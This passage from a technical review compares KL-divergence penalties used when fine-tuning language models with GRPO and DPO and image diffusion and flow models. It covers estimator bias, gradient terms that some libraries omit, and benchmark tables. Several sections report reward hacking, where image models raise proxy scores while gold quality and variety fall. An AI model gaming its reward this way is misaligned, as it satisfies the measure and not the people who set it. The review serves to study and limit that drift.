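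The two stable settings also differed in accuracy. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Both models therefore did better with the correct gradient, but only Qwen gained more outside the training domain, mathematics.

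However, the two penalties can restrain the model by different amounts at the same β. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss gives a gradient about twice as large as the true one. Lower values of β gave better accuracy in both settings, and the models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the starting model in forward KL. Part of the gain from k1 in the reward may therefore come from weaker restraint. Comparing the two at equal measured drift would separate the effect of weaker restraint from any other advantage of k1 in the reward.

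Tang and Munos plotted reward against sequence-level KL for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, while k1 in the loss had a higher KL at the same reward. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference.

The choice mattered much more when the policies started far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL. Using k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. The missing future term is therefore a practical problem when the policies are far apart, as they may become in long training runs.

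#### When a penalty in the reward causes collapse

*What Broke & Why* advises putting the KL penalty in the reward until libraries correct k3. This can fail badly with GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems, and all three collapsed when the penalty was part of the reward.

The likely cause is GRPO's normalisation. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all correct and have log ratios of 39, 40, 40 and 41. They are equally good, so their advantages should be zero. But if the reward includes a penalty of β times the log ratio, the rewards differ by multiples of β, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether β is 1 or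 0.0001. When the responses to a prompt all succeed or all fail, the penalty is therefore the entire training signal, and a small β does not weaken it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues give a more general argument. If a prompt's success rate is p, training on normalised correct-or-incorrect rewards follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. This is the ordinary reward gradient multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is very large when p is near 0 or 1. A penalty included in the reward is multiplied by the same factor, which is not part of the intended objective.

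This explains why Shah and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the reward was stable. Their main experiments subtracted the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by a standard deviation. The placement of the penalty has to be judged together with how the algorithm computes advantages.

Yao, Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, FRPO, which first normalises the original reward. It then subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log ratios from each token's advantage, which restores the future term. The table gives the percentage of problems from two years of the AIME competition that were solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

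| Model and test | No penalty | k3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AIME24 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| 1.7B, AIME25 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| 4B, AIME24 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| 4B, AIME25 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30B, AIME24 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| 30B, AIME25 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO scored highest on all six benchmarks with the largest model, but the ordinary loss penalty scored highest on four of the six with the 4-billion-parameter model. So although a more accurate gradient enforces the stated objective better, it does not guarantee better scores.

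### A contrary result for diffusion language models

In diffusion language models, the k2 estimate of the KL worked as a loss term, but k3 failed. These models fill in masked tokens over many steps, in no fixed order, so they don't supply the left-to-right token probabilities that GRPO needs. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response, and calculates the KL estimate from the difference between the two policies' bounds.

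When LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on small Sudoku puzzles, the reward stayed low with k3. With k1, the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero, while the KL estimate became negative. Only k2 gave stable learning, and it reached the highest reward.

k1 fails because its gradient is zero, and k3 fails because it takes an exponential over a whole response. Suppose a 400-token response has a log ratio of −0.05 at every token. k3 adds up to 0.51 when calculated token by token, but it contains a term of e²⁰, about 485 million, when calculated once for the whole response. Ou and colleagues observed rare, extreme spikes of this kind in both the estimate and its gradient.

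Replacing k3 with k2 in an existing token-level method changed accuracy at three response lengths from 26.7%, 24.1% and 15.9% to 26.3%, 23.1% and 18.8%. These results are consistent with the stable runs that used token-level k3, and they show that an estimator's safety depends on whether it is applied to tokens or to whole responses. Even with k2, the penalty in these models is a surrogate in two ways, because k2 stands in for the KL divergence and the log ratio is computed from bounds rather than exact probabilities.

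### Samples from an older policy

The formulas above assume samples from the current policy π. When the samples come from an older behaviour policy μ, the average of k1 is KL(μ‖ρ) − KL(μ‖π), which can fall even as π moves away from the reference policy ρ.

Suppose the trained policy assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes, but the samples come from a behaviour policy equal to the reference, which assigns 0.5 to each. The true reverse KL is 0.37 nats and the forward KL is 0.51, while k1 averages −0.51 and k3 averages 1.27. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 remains non-negative on samples from any source other than the trained policy, but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

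The standard correction multiplies each estimate by w = π/μ. When the product is in the loss, this also repairs the gradient, because the weight contains the policy:

∇(w · k) = w · (∇k + k · ∇log π).

With the importance weight w, both parts of the gradient appear even at the first step, when w equals 1. An importance-weighted k3 in the loss can therefore give the correct gradient, while a plain k3 does not.

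As with the training-inference mismatch, token-level weights do not correct the contexts. Amini and colleagues derive the sequence-level version, which uses the much noisier ratio for the entire response. *Constella* (2026), a study of vision-language models, adds that the sampler must give some probability to every token the policy could choose. Sampling filters that exclude unlikely tokens break this condition. Capping the weights also leaves a bias, which *Constella* bounds in proportion to the probability mass that the capped weights do not cover.

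Despite these biases, a penalty can stabilize training on stale data. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or with k3 in the loss, although neither gives the exact gradient in this setting.

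### A less noisy estimate

Much of the noise in k1 is avoidable. The model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary to sample each token, but k1 uses only the probability of the sampled token. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator of Amini and colleagues instead calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these values along the sampled response, so the only remaining randomness is in which contexts are sampled.

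The result is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. In the film-review experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, roughly as much as doubling the number of samples would. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but it requires both policies' probabilities for the full vocabulary.

Even when the token-level KL is computed exactly, its gradient has two parts. Differentiating the KL at each position gives only the first part. It omits the effect of earlier tokens on which contexts arise, which is the same future term that a sampled token-level penalty omits. Amini and colleagues add this second part by multiplying each position's KL by the gradient of the log-probability of the text before it.

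In five runs with each estimator, the new gradient estimate gave much more consistent rewards and KL values than k1. Another 18 models were then trained with each estimator, using β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator, rising to 95% among those with a KL below 5 nats. The experiments used GPT-2 on a small task, so the size of the benefit for long reasoning responses is uncertain.

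### Averages that hide the length

A correct token-level estimate can still make drift look small, because GRPO averages its penalty over the tokens of each response, whereas sequence-level KL is a sum. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 4,000 tokens gives a sequence-level KL of 40 nats. That is large enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference policy would write about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

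The average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs. A value of 0.01 could come from a slight divergence at all 4,000 positions, or from 10 nats at each of four positions and none elsewhere. If the policy then learns to add 4,000 tokens on which it agrees with the reference, the average falls to 0.005 while the total remains 40 nats.

The effect of averaging the penalty over a response's tokens depends on whether the algorithm also averages the reward term. GRPO divides both by the response length, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token is unchanged, but each token in a 4,000-token response has one-fortieth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. If a method subtracts the averaged log ratio from an undivided reward, the penalty itself becomes weaker as the response gets longer. With β = 0.1, a drift of 40 nats over 4,000 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.001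 instead of 4.

### Recipes without a penalty

Some recent recipes remove the penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, whose developers argue that removing it allows more exploration and saves memory, since the reference model no longer has to be kept in memory. Shah and colleagues also note that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term.

Omitting the KL penalty is easiest to defend when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, using fresh samples, and it did best with no penalty. The 30-billion-parameter model of Yao, Wang and colleagues did better on all six mathematics benchmarks with no penalty than with k3 in the loss.

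But their 4-billion-parameter model did better with k3 in the loss on all six. This result and the instability of asynchronous training suggest that the penalty sometimes helps optimisation itself, apart from any role in limiting reward hacking. It is also hard to tell from mathematics benchmark scores what else has changed in the policy.

A developer who removes the penalty can still measure drift by periodically scoring a sample of responses with a copy of the reference policy, outside the training loop. This takes a small fraction of the compute needed to score every batch.

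## Diffusion models: a limit on denoising steps in place of a limit on images

A language model's response contains every token the model sampled, so the KL between whole responses accounts for all of the sampling. A diffusion model produces an image through a long series of random denoising steps, and the user sees only the final image. The aim is to limit endpoint KL, the divergence between final images, but this is intractable, so training usually limits path KL, the divergence between denoising paths.

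The process starts from noise, x_T, drawn from a standard normal distribution. At each step, a network predicts the mean of the next image, x_{t−1}, from the current noisy image, x_t, and the prompt, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ_t. After T steps, the result is the final image, x₀. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) treat this chain as a reinforcement-learning problem in which x_t is the state, x_{t−1} is the action and the reward depends only on x₀. They would also prefer a KL penalty on x₀ alone, but apply it to the steps as a substitute.

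### From steps to images

Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the KLs between the two models' denoising steps is at least the KL between their final images. The data-processing inequality already implies that the KL between the models' full denoising paths is at least the KL between their final images, so all that remains is to split the path KL into a sum over steps.

The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each step, so the log ratio of two path probabilities is a sum. The starting noise has the same distribution under both models and drops out. Averaging the rest over the policy's own paths gives

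KL(π(x₀)‖ρ(x₀)) ≤ path KL = Σₜ E[ KL( π(x_{t−1}|x_t) ‖ ρ(x_{t−1}|x_t) ) ].

Each term on the right is easy to compute with the Gaussian formula from the TRPO example, d²/(2σ_t²), where d is the distance between the two models' predicted means, so the sampled estimators that cause trouble in language models are unnecessary. The only remaining randomness is in which noisy images the policy visits.

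The slack in the inequality also has an exact form. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, split the path KL by the final image instead of by steps:

path KL = endpoint KL + E[ KL( π(x₁…x_T | x₀) ‖ ρ(x₁…x_T | x₀) ) ].

The last term compares the paths by which the two models arrive at the same image.

A one-step chain shows how large the slack can be. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let the reference policy produce x₀ by adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to x₁. The reference images then have variance 1.01.

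| Change to the policy | Path KL | Endpoint KL |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the mean of x₀ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Replace x₁ by −x₁ | 200 | 0 |

Adding 0.1 shifts the mean of the step by one standard deviation of its noise, which gives a KL divergence of 0.1²/(2 × 0.01) = 0.5 nats for the step. The divergence between the image distributions is only 0.1²/(2 × 1.01) ≈ 0.005 nats, because the shift is small compared with the spread of the images. Replacing x₁ with −x₁ shifts the mean of the step by 2x₁, which gives an average divergence of 200 nats for the step. But −x₁ has the same distribution as x₁, so the distribution of images stays the same and only the pairing between starting noise and image changes.

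When a method computes path KL as derived, a limit of 1 nat on the path guarantees at most 1 nat on the images, so any error makes the constraint stricter than intended. Under ratio clipping, by contrast, the policy can move much further than the nominal limit.

#### A strict measure at a low price

A stricter limit is useful only if it is tight enough to affect training. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, with a weight of 10 on the reward and 0.01 on the path KL. At those weights, the penalty for 1,000 nats of path KL cancels a one-point gain in ImageReward. For training on many prompts, they lowered the KL weight to 0.001.

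Such small KL penalty weights are understandable, because KL adds up over every number in an image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises a compressed grid of 16,384 numbers, and shifting each of them by a tenth of a step's standard deviation adds 82 nats in that step alone. But with such small weights, the policy can reach a path KL far above 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a useful bound on total variation distance.

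The penalty still helped on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Training without it produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it produced images that scored high on both ImageReward and a separate model of aesthetic quality. After training on 183 prompts, average ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, and the aesthetic score went from 5.31 to 5.35. The comparison with and without a penalty covers only one prompt and 50 images per model, so it is modest evidence that the penalty slows harmful drift, and it doesn't test the bound.

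Some large changes to the images are also desirable. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning made it draw flowers and raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. Even an exact limit on how much the images could change would have worked against this correction.

### Where practice loses the bound

Fan and colleagues don't follow the full gradient of the path KL. They leave out the effect of earlier steps on the KL at later ones, the same future term that token-level penalties miss in language models. They did this to save computation and report that training worked well without the term. The summed KL is still a valid bound whenever someone measures it, but the partial gradient no longer gives the direction that reduces it fastest.

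A larger gap appears in newer image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use flow matching. Their networks predict a velocity, the direction in which a partly noisy image should move. The usual sampler follows this velocity without adding noise, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that applies GRPO to these models, therefore adds noise during training and adjusts the velocity to compensate. It combines GRPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

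With Gaussian noise, the KL at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' velocities. The proportionality factor depends on the noise level, and many methods drop or replace it. Passaro and colleagues call the resulting penalty a velocity anchor and note that only a suitably weighted form equals the path KL.

The correct weights follow from a formula in *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024). Let n be the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, and suppose each noisy image is a linear mixture of the two. Under the noise schedule that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues recommend, path KL weights a squared velocity difference by (1 − n)/n. The next table compares this weight with those that Passaro and colleagues derive for three recent methods.

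| Penalty | Weight at n = 0.1 | At n = 0.5 | At n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path KL | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAM | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| AdvantageFlow | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Path KL puts 81 times as much weight on a change at n = 0.1 as on the same change at n = 0.9, while RAM puts nine times as much weight on the noisier change, at n = 0.9. Multiplying these penalties by a constant cannot remove the mismatch, because the weight in path KL grows without limit as the image becomes clean. A policy can therefore have a small velocity penalty and a large path KL, so the penalty no longer gives an upper bound on the KL between images.

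These methods also compare the two models' velocities at finished images mixed with fresh noise, instead of at the noisy images the sampler passed through. RAM's derivation starts from a control problem with an exact path cost, but sets a correction term to zero. Passaro and colleagues consider the derivation poorly justified without that term, although they also describe RAM as the best method of its kind and build on it.

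Even the correctly weighted path KL depends on the sampler. In Flow-GRPO, the variance of the added noise is proportional to a²·n/(1 − n), where a is a setting. Repeating the calculation for this sampler multiplies the weights by (1 + a²/2)²/(2a²). This factor is 1 when a is √2 and about 50 when a is 0.1, so the same change to the network, at the same noisy image, can add about 50 times as many nats under the less noisy sampler. With no noise, that change makes the path KL infinite. Path KL values reported under different noise settings therefore aren't comparable.

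### The starting noise and the sampler

The KL-regularised objective has a known optimum, the reference policy tilted by exp(r/β). Replacing endpoint KL with path KL changes this optimum, because training leaves the distribution of the starting noise alone. For each starting noise x_T, the best policy under the path penalty is

π(x₀|x_T) = ρ(x₀|x_T) · exp( r(x₀)/β ) / Z(x_T).

The intended optimum has a single normalizing constant Z for all images, but under the path penalty each starting noise has its own. Suppose one starting noise leads only to poor images and another only to excellent ones. The intended optimum would produce the excellent images more often. Under the path penalty, both starting noises keep their original share of the output, and training can only shift probability among the images reachable from each one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function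 bias.

In the one-step chain, let the reward equal x₀ and let β be 1. The intended optimum moves the average image from 0 to 1.01. Under the path penalty, with x₁ fixed, the policy can tilt only the final noise, whose variance is 0.01, so the average moves to 0.01. Lowering β to about 0.01 would produce the intended shift, with a path KL of 51 nats and an endpoint KL of 0.5 nats. This works because the reward is linear. With other rewards, the policy would end with the wrong distribution at every β.

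The bias vanishes if the starting noise carries no information about the final image, because Z(x_T) is then the same for every x_T and the optimum under the path penalty is exactly the intended one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process memoryless. For straight-line mixtures, their schedule sets the variance of the added noise to 2n/(1 − n), which is infinite at the start, erasing the starting noise, and falls to zero as the image is completed. In a test on a one-dimensional model, fine-tuning reached the target distribution with this schedule but not with constant noise.

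A memoryless process also removes the slack at the optimum. The reward depends only on the image, so changing the route to a given image doesn't increase it, and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's routes. Passaro and colleagues show that the slack term is then zero. In the one-step chain, a memoryless reference would ignore x₁ and draw x₀ directly with variance 1.01, and adding 0.1 to the mean would produce a divergence of 0.005 nats on both the path and the images. Some slack can remain before training reaches the optimum.

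#### Sampling differently after training

Developers often train with added noise and then generate images without it, because the noiseless sampler needs fewer steps. This is harmless for the pretrained model, since in theory all these samplers produce the same distribution of images. The equivalence relies on a fixed relation between the velocity and the distribution of noisy images, and fine-tuning can break that relation. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within the family of samplers they study, only the memoryless schedule preserves it. After fine-tuning with any other schedule, a KL measured during training may not apply to the images users see.

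In an extreme case of the one-step chain, the policy rounds x₁ to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before adding noise. Rounding moves x₁ by at most 0.05, the path KL is only 0.04 nats, and the noisy images are almost indistinguishable from the reference policy's. If the noise is omitted, the policy can produce only multiples of 0.1, while the reference policy still produces every value, so the endpoint KL is infinite and the total variation is 1.

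A practical drawback of the memoryless schedule is that its early steps are extremely noisy. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, train with the noiseless sampler instead and report much faster convergence. They acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly reach the tilted distribution. They also correct only the last few denoising steps, which cut the time per update on a 4-billion-parameter model from 345 to 32 seconds.

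Their penalty is an increasing function of the size of the change in velocity, such as its square or fourth power. Without noise, this penalty limits how far the model moves an image, but it isn't a KL divergence. The KL divergence produced by a given move depends on how varied the images are. Moving every image by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats if the images have a standard deviation of 1, but 50 nats if they have a standard deviation of 0.01.

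### Clipping when the actions are Gaussian

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, a similar method, also use PPO's clipping rule. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) found that the rule acted very unevenly in these models. No ratio in the Flow-GRPO run exceeded the upper limit at any recorded denoising step, so clipping never restrained an update towards a highly rewarded image. Ratios often fell below the lower limit, but only at the final step.

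The cause is visible in the formula for a Gaussian ratio. Suppose an update moves the mean of a step by d standard deviations of that step's noise. For a sample from the behaviour policy,

log ratio = d·z − d²/2,

where z is a standard normal variable that measures how far the sample happened to lie in the direction of the move. The log ratio has a mean of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d, so its mean lies d/2 standard deviations below zero. For small d this hardly matters. But d combines the changes to every number in the image. If the image has 10,000 numbers and each mean moves by 0.04 standard deviations, d is 0.04 × √10,000 = 4, and a sample must be two standard deviations above average for its ratio even to reach 1.

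The average log ratio under the behaviour policy is always −KL(μ‖π), so it is negative for tokens as well as for images. Wang, Liang and colleagues present the negative mean as a difference from language models, but only the size of the effect differs, because one denoising step changes thousands of numbers at once and one token is a single choice.

They also report that the average ratio is below 1. The average of the exact ratio under the behaviour policy is always 1, with a few very large ratios making up for many small ones, so the reported ratios cannot be exact. The software probably averages the log ratios for the numbers in the image instead of adding them, which would also explain why the reported ratios lie within about 0.001 of 1. In the example, the averaged log ratio would have a mean of −0.0008 and a standard deviation of 0.0004. With the clipping range used for Flow-GRPO, 0.9999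 to 1.0001, about 1% of samples would exceed the upper limit and 96% would fall below the lower one.

GRPO-Guard adds d²/2 back to the log ratio, which centres it on zero, and rescales it so that its spread is similar at every step. It also reweights the steps, whose gradients had differed in size by a factor of about 20. The adjusted value restores the balance between the two clipping limits, but it is no longer a probability ratio, so clipping it doesn't correspond to any particular limit on divergence.

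The experiments used three proxy rewards. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The text-rendering reward checks whether requested words are legible, and PickScore predicts human preferences. The gold score averages three other learned measures of image quality, scaled so that the model before training scores 1. None of the runs had a KL penalty. The baseline was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO for Flux.1-dev, another image generator.

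| Model and proxy reward | Proxy before training | Baseline: proxy, gold | GRPO-Guard: proxy, gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion, text | 0.58 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1, 1.16 | 23.3, 1.20 |
| Flux, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80, 0.88 | 0.81, 1.02 |
| Flux, text | 0.60 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.89, 1.02 |

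At nearly equal proxy scores, GRPO-Guard had a higher gold score than the baseline in all five comparisons. In four of them, the baseline's gold score fell below its starting value while its proxy score rose, which is reward hacking. GRPO-Guard almost entirely prevented the fall in three of these four cases, but on GenEval with Stable Diffusion its gold score also fell, by 11%.

Part of GRPO-Guard's gain may come from its lower learning rates, which were between a third and two-thirds of the baseline's. A separate test supports the explanation based on the ratios, since centring them was enough to reduce the decline in gold score considerably. In the PickScore runs, the gold score rose under both methods, even though Flow-GRPO's model distorted people's bodies and drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise. The gold score can't detect this loss of variety because it rates one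 image at a time.

### Penalising only the doubtful images

A uniform KL penalty reduces reward hacking but slows learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that only images with misleading rewards need a penalty. Its method ranks each image in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. If an image ranks much higher on the proxy than on the others, the method treats its reward as doubtful. Only these images, about 10% of the total, receive the KL penalty.

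GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy whenever the KL between them exceeds a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. Finally, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group, which favours variety among good images.

The next table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 training steps on text rendering and 2,000 on GenEval. HPSv3 is a learned measure of human preference that was not used in training. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between images generated from the same prompt.

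| Method | Text: proxy, HPSv3, diversity | GenEval: proxy, HPSv3, diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58, 9.70, 21.8 | 0.63, 9.70, 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93, 8.11, 18.2 | 0.95, 6.73, 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty | 0.86, 9.89, 21.3 | 0.81, 10.17, 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91, 9.22, 19.9 | 0.95, 8.61, 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92, 9.75, 21.6 | 0.95, 9.27, 25.0 |

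The selective penalty recovers most of the proxy reward that a uniform penalty gives up, and avoids most of the damage seen without a penalty. But the uniform penalty has the best HPSv3 score on both tasks. The comparison matches the methods on number of steps, not on proxy score, so it doesn't show which would preserve more quality at the same proxy reward. The diversity measure appears to use the same image features that GARDO rewards during training, so GARDO's gain in diversity is less surprising than its gain in HPSv3.

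GARDO's rule limits drift much less than the path KL it starts from. It averages the KL over only a tenth of the images, chosen for their doubtful rewards, so it does not bound how far the policy moves on the others. If all three reward models overrate the same images, those rewards look trustworthy and the images go unpenalised. GARDO also resets the reference policy, so, as with other methods that do this, the total drift can be larger than the measured KL indicates.

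He and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, and one of their experiments supports this view. They trained the model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO with a strong uniform penalty 9%, GRPO with no penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. A strong penalty makes the task hard to learn because it keeps the model close to a reference policy that rarely draws ten objects correctly.

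### Penalising changes in the images themselves

Path KL charges for changes in denoising that leave the images unchanged, and the weaker surrogates miss changes that matter. Passaro and colleagues, in work from October 2026, instead compare samples of finished images. Their method, distributional functional rewards (DFR), gives each image an extra reward that depends on the other images the policy produces. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from pairs of samples. Its extra reward for an image x is

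(average distance from x to the policy's other images) − (average distance from x to the reference policy's images).

Here "distance" is the ordinary distance between compressed images, raised to a power between 0 and 2. The first average discourages the policy from producing near-copies, and the second keeps it close to the reference images. Swapping x₁ and −x₁ in the one-step chain leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so its MMD from the reference stays at zero. Another version of DFR measures only variety, using DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people.

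Passaro and colleagues add the DFR reward to RAM and keep the velocity anchor for stability. A higher β means a stronger anchor. To compare methods fairly, they stop each run when it first reaches a chosen proxy score, then measure drift and diversity on 64 images per prompt. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the original model's images, which compares the means and covariances of image features.

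| Method | GenEval 0.95: drift, diversity | GenEval 0.96: drift, diversity | Text 0.96: drift, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | –, 0.302 | –, 0.302 | –, 0.258 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114, 0.155 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117, 0.170 | 120, 0.174 | 219, 0.128 |
| RAM, best higher β | 113, 0.184 | Not reached | 137, 0.192 |
| DFR with MMD | 111, 0.200 | 111, 0.196 | 125, 0.197 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 115, 0.218 | 114, 0.225 | 136, 0.224 |

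A stronger anchor reduces drift, but only up to a point. On GenEval, RAM with β = 3 did not reach 0.96 on all three random seeds, and with β = 4 it did not reach 0.95. DFR reached 0.96 with less drift than RAM and up to 29% more diversity. At 0.95, the MMD version and the best RAM setting differ in drift by no more than the variation between seeds, so the advantage there is in diversity. The MMD reward needed only eight reference images per prompt and no separate image-recognition model. Distributional rewards added 3–9% to the time per training step.

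These results fit the view that some of the velocity anchor's penalty falls on changes that don't affect the images. They don't establish it, because DFR adds a second source of regularisation and nobody measured the slack. Fréchet distances from 64 images are also biased upwards, so even an unchanged model would score well above zero, and the percentage differences are hard to interpret. All the methods lost much of the original variety. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO kept about half of it, and the best version of DFR kept about three-quarters.

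MMD is also far less sensitive than KL to rare outputs. Suppose the policy starts to produce some new kind of image 1% of the time, and the reference policy produces it once in a billion attempts. The reverse KL between the images is about 0.15 nats. The method penalises the squared MMD, which grows with the square of the new images' share, so the penalty is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the policy produced only the new images. With a few dozen samples per prompt, most batches wouldn't contain any of the new images.

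## Preference losses: constraints on recorded pairs, with and without a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) trains a language model on recorded comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each record holds a prompt, a preferred response w and a rejected response l. DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF, but the RLHF penalty averages over the policy's own responses, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the recorded ones. People often describe the two methods as equivalent because they share an objective, which overlooks this difference.

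### From the objective to a loss on pairs

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective is the reference policy tilted by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + β · log Z.

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, called its implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also uses to fit reward models, links rewards to people's choices. It sets the probability that people prefer w to l at σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels log Z, which nobody can compute. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choice:

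−log σ( β · [ log( π(w)/ρ(w) ) − log( π(l)/ρ(l) ) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap. A gradient step raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l), with both changes weighted by β · σ(−β · gap). The reference policy appears only in this weight, which is why *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference policy a "data weight adjuster". Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so the gap starts at zero and σ(−β · gap) starts at one half, then shrinks as the gap grows.

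The weight never becomes negative, so a pair never pulls the policy back towards the reference. If some people prefer w and others prefer l, the opposing gradients balance at a finite gap. The data often contain only one judgement on a pair, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.45 to the preferred response, 0.45 to the rejected one and 0.10 to a response that is not in any recorded pair. The table compares two trained policies.

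| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unrecorded | Log-ratio gap | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | log 9 | 0.33 |
| Far | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | log 9 | 1.79 |

Both policies make the preferred response nine times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss at every β. At β = 1, both minimise the loss if 90% of people prefer the first response, because σ(log 9) = 0.9. Longer training or more votes on the same pair would not distinguish them.

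The far policy produces the preferred response only a fifth as often as the reference policy does. Its reverse KL could rise further, to a maximum of 2.3 nats, if the unrecorded response took all the probability. The maximum is this low only because the reference policy gives that response a probability of 0.10. If that probability were one in a million, the maximum would be 13.8 nats.

RLHF needs a reward for the unrecorded response before it can choose between the policies. With β = 1, the near policy is optimal if the reward model scores that response 0.6 below the preferred one, and the far policy is optimal if the reward model scores it 3.8 above. RLHF can therefore make the same mistake, but only if its reward model is badly wrong. If the reward model never scores the unrecorded response above the preferred one, the optimal policy gives the unrecorded response a probability of at most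 17%.

### Responses that the reference policy does not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that a policy can fit DPO's training data almost perfectly and still have an infinite reverse KL from the reference policy. Their example has three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference policy. They assume that the implicit reward DPO learns has a mean squared error of at most a small ε over responses drawn from the reference policy.

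A policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε on both covered responses satisfies the assumption. Its probability for each covered response is the optimal probability multiplied by exp(−√ε/β). These two probabilities add up to less than 1, so the policy assigns the remainder to the uncovered response. The reference policy never produces that response, so the reverse KL is infinite.

With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the reward error is only 0.01, but the uncovered response receives about 9.5% of the probability. The error is the same for both covered responses, so it cancels in the log-ratio gap and does not change the DPO loss. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets a finite target for the same gap. The near and far policies also have equal loss under IPO.

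A small mean squared error does not guarantee a small forward KL either. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, and the implicit reward is zero except for one response, where it is 100. If the reference policy writes that response once in 100 million attempts, the mean squared error is 100²/10⁸, or 0.0001. At β = 1, however, the policy writes this response almost every time, and its forward KL is about 82 nats.

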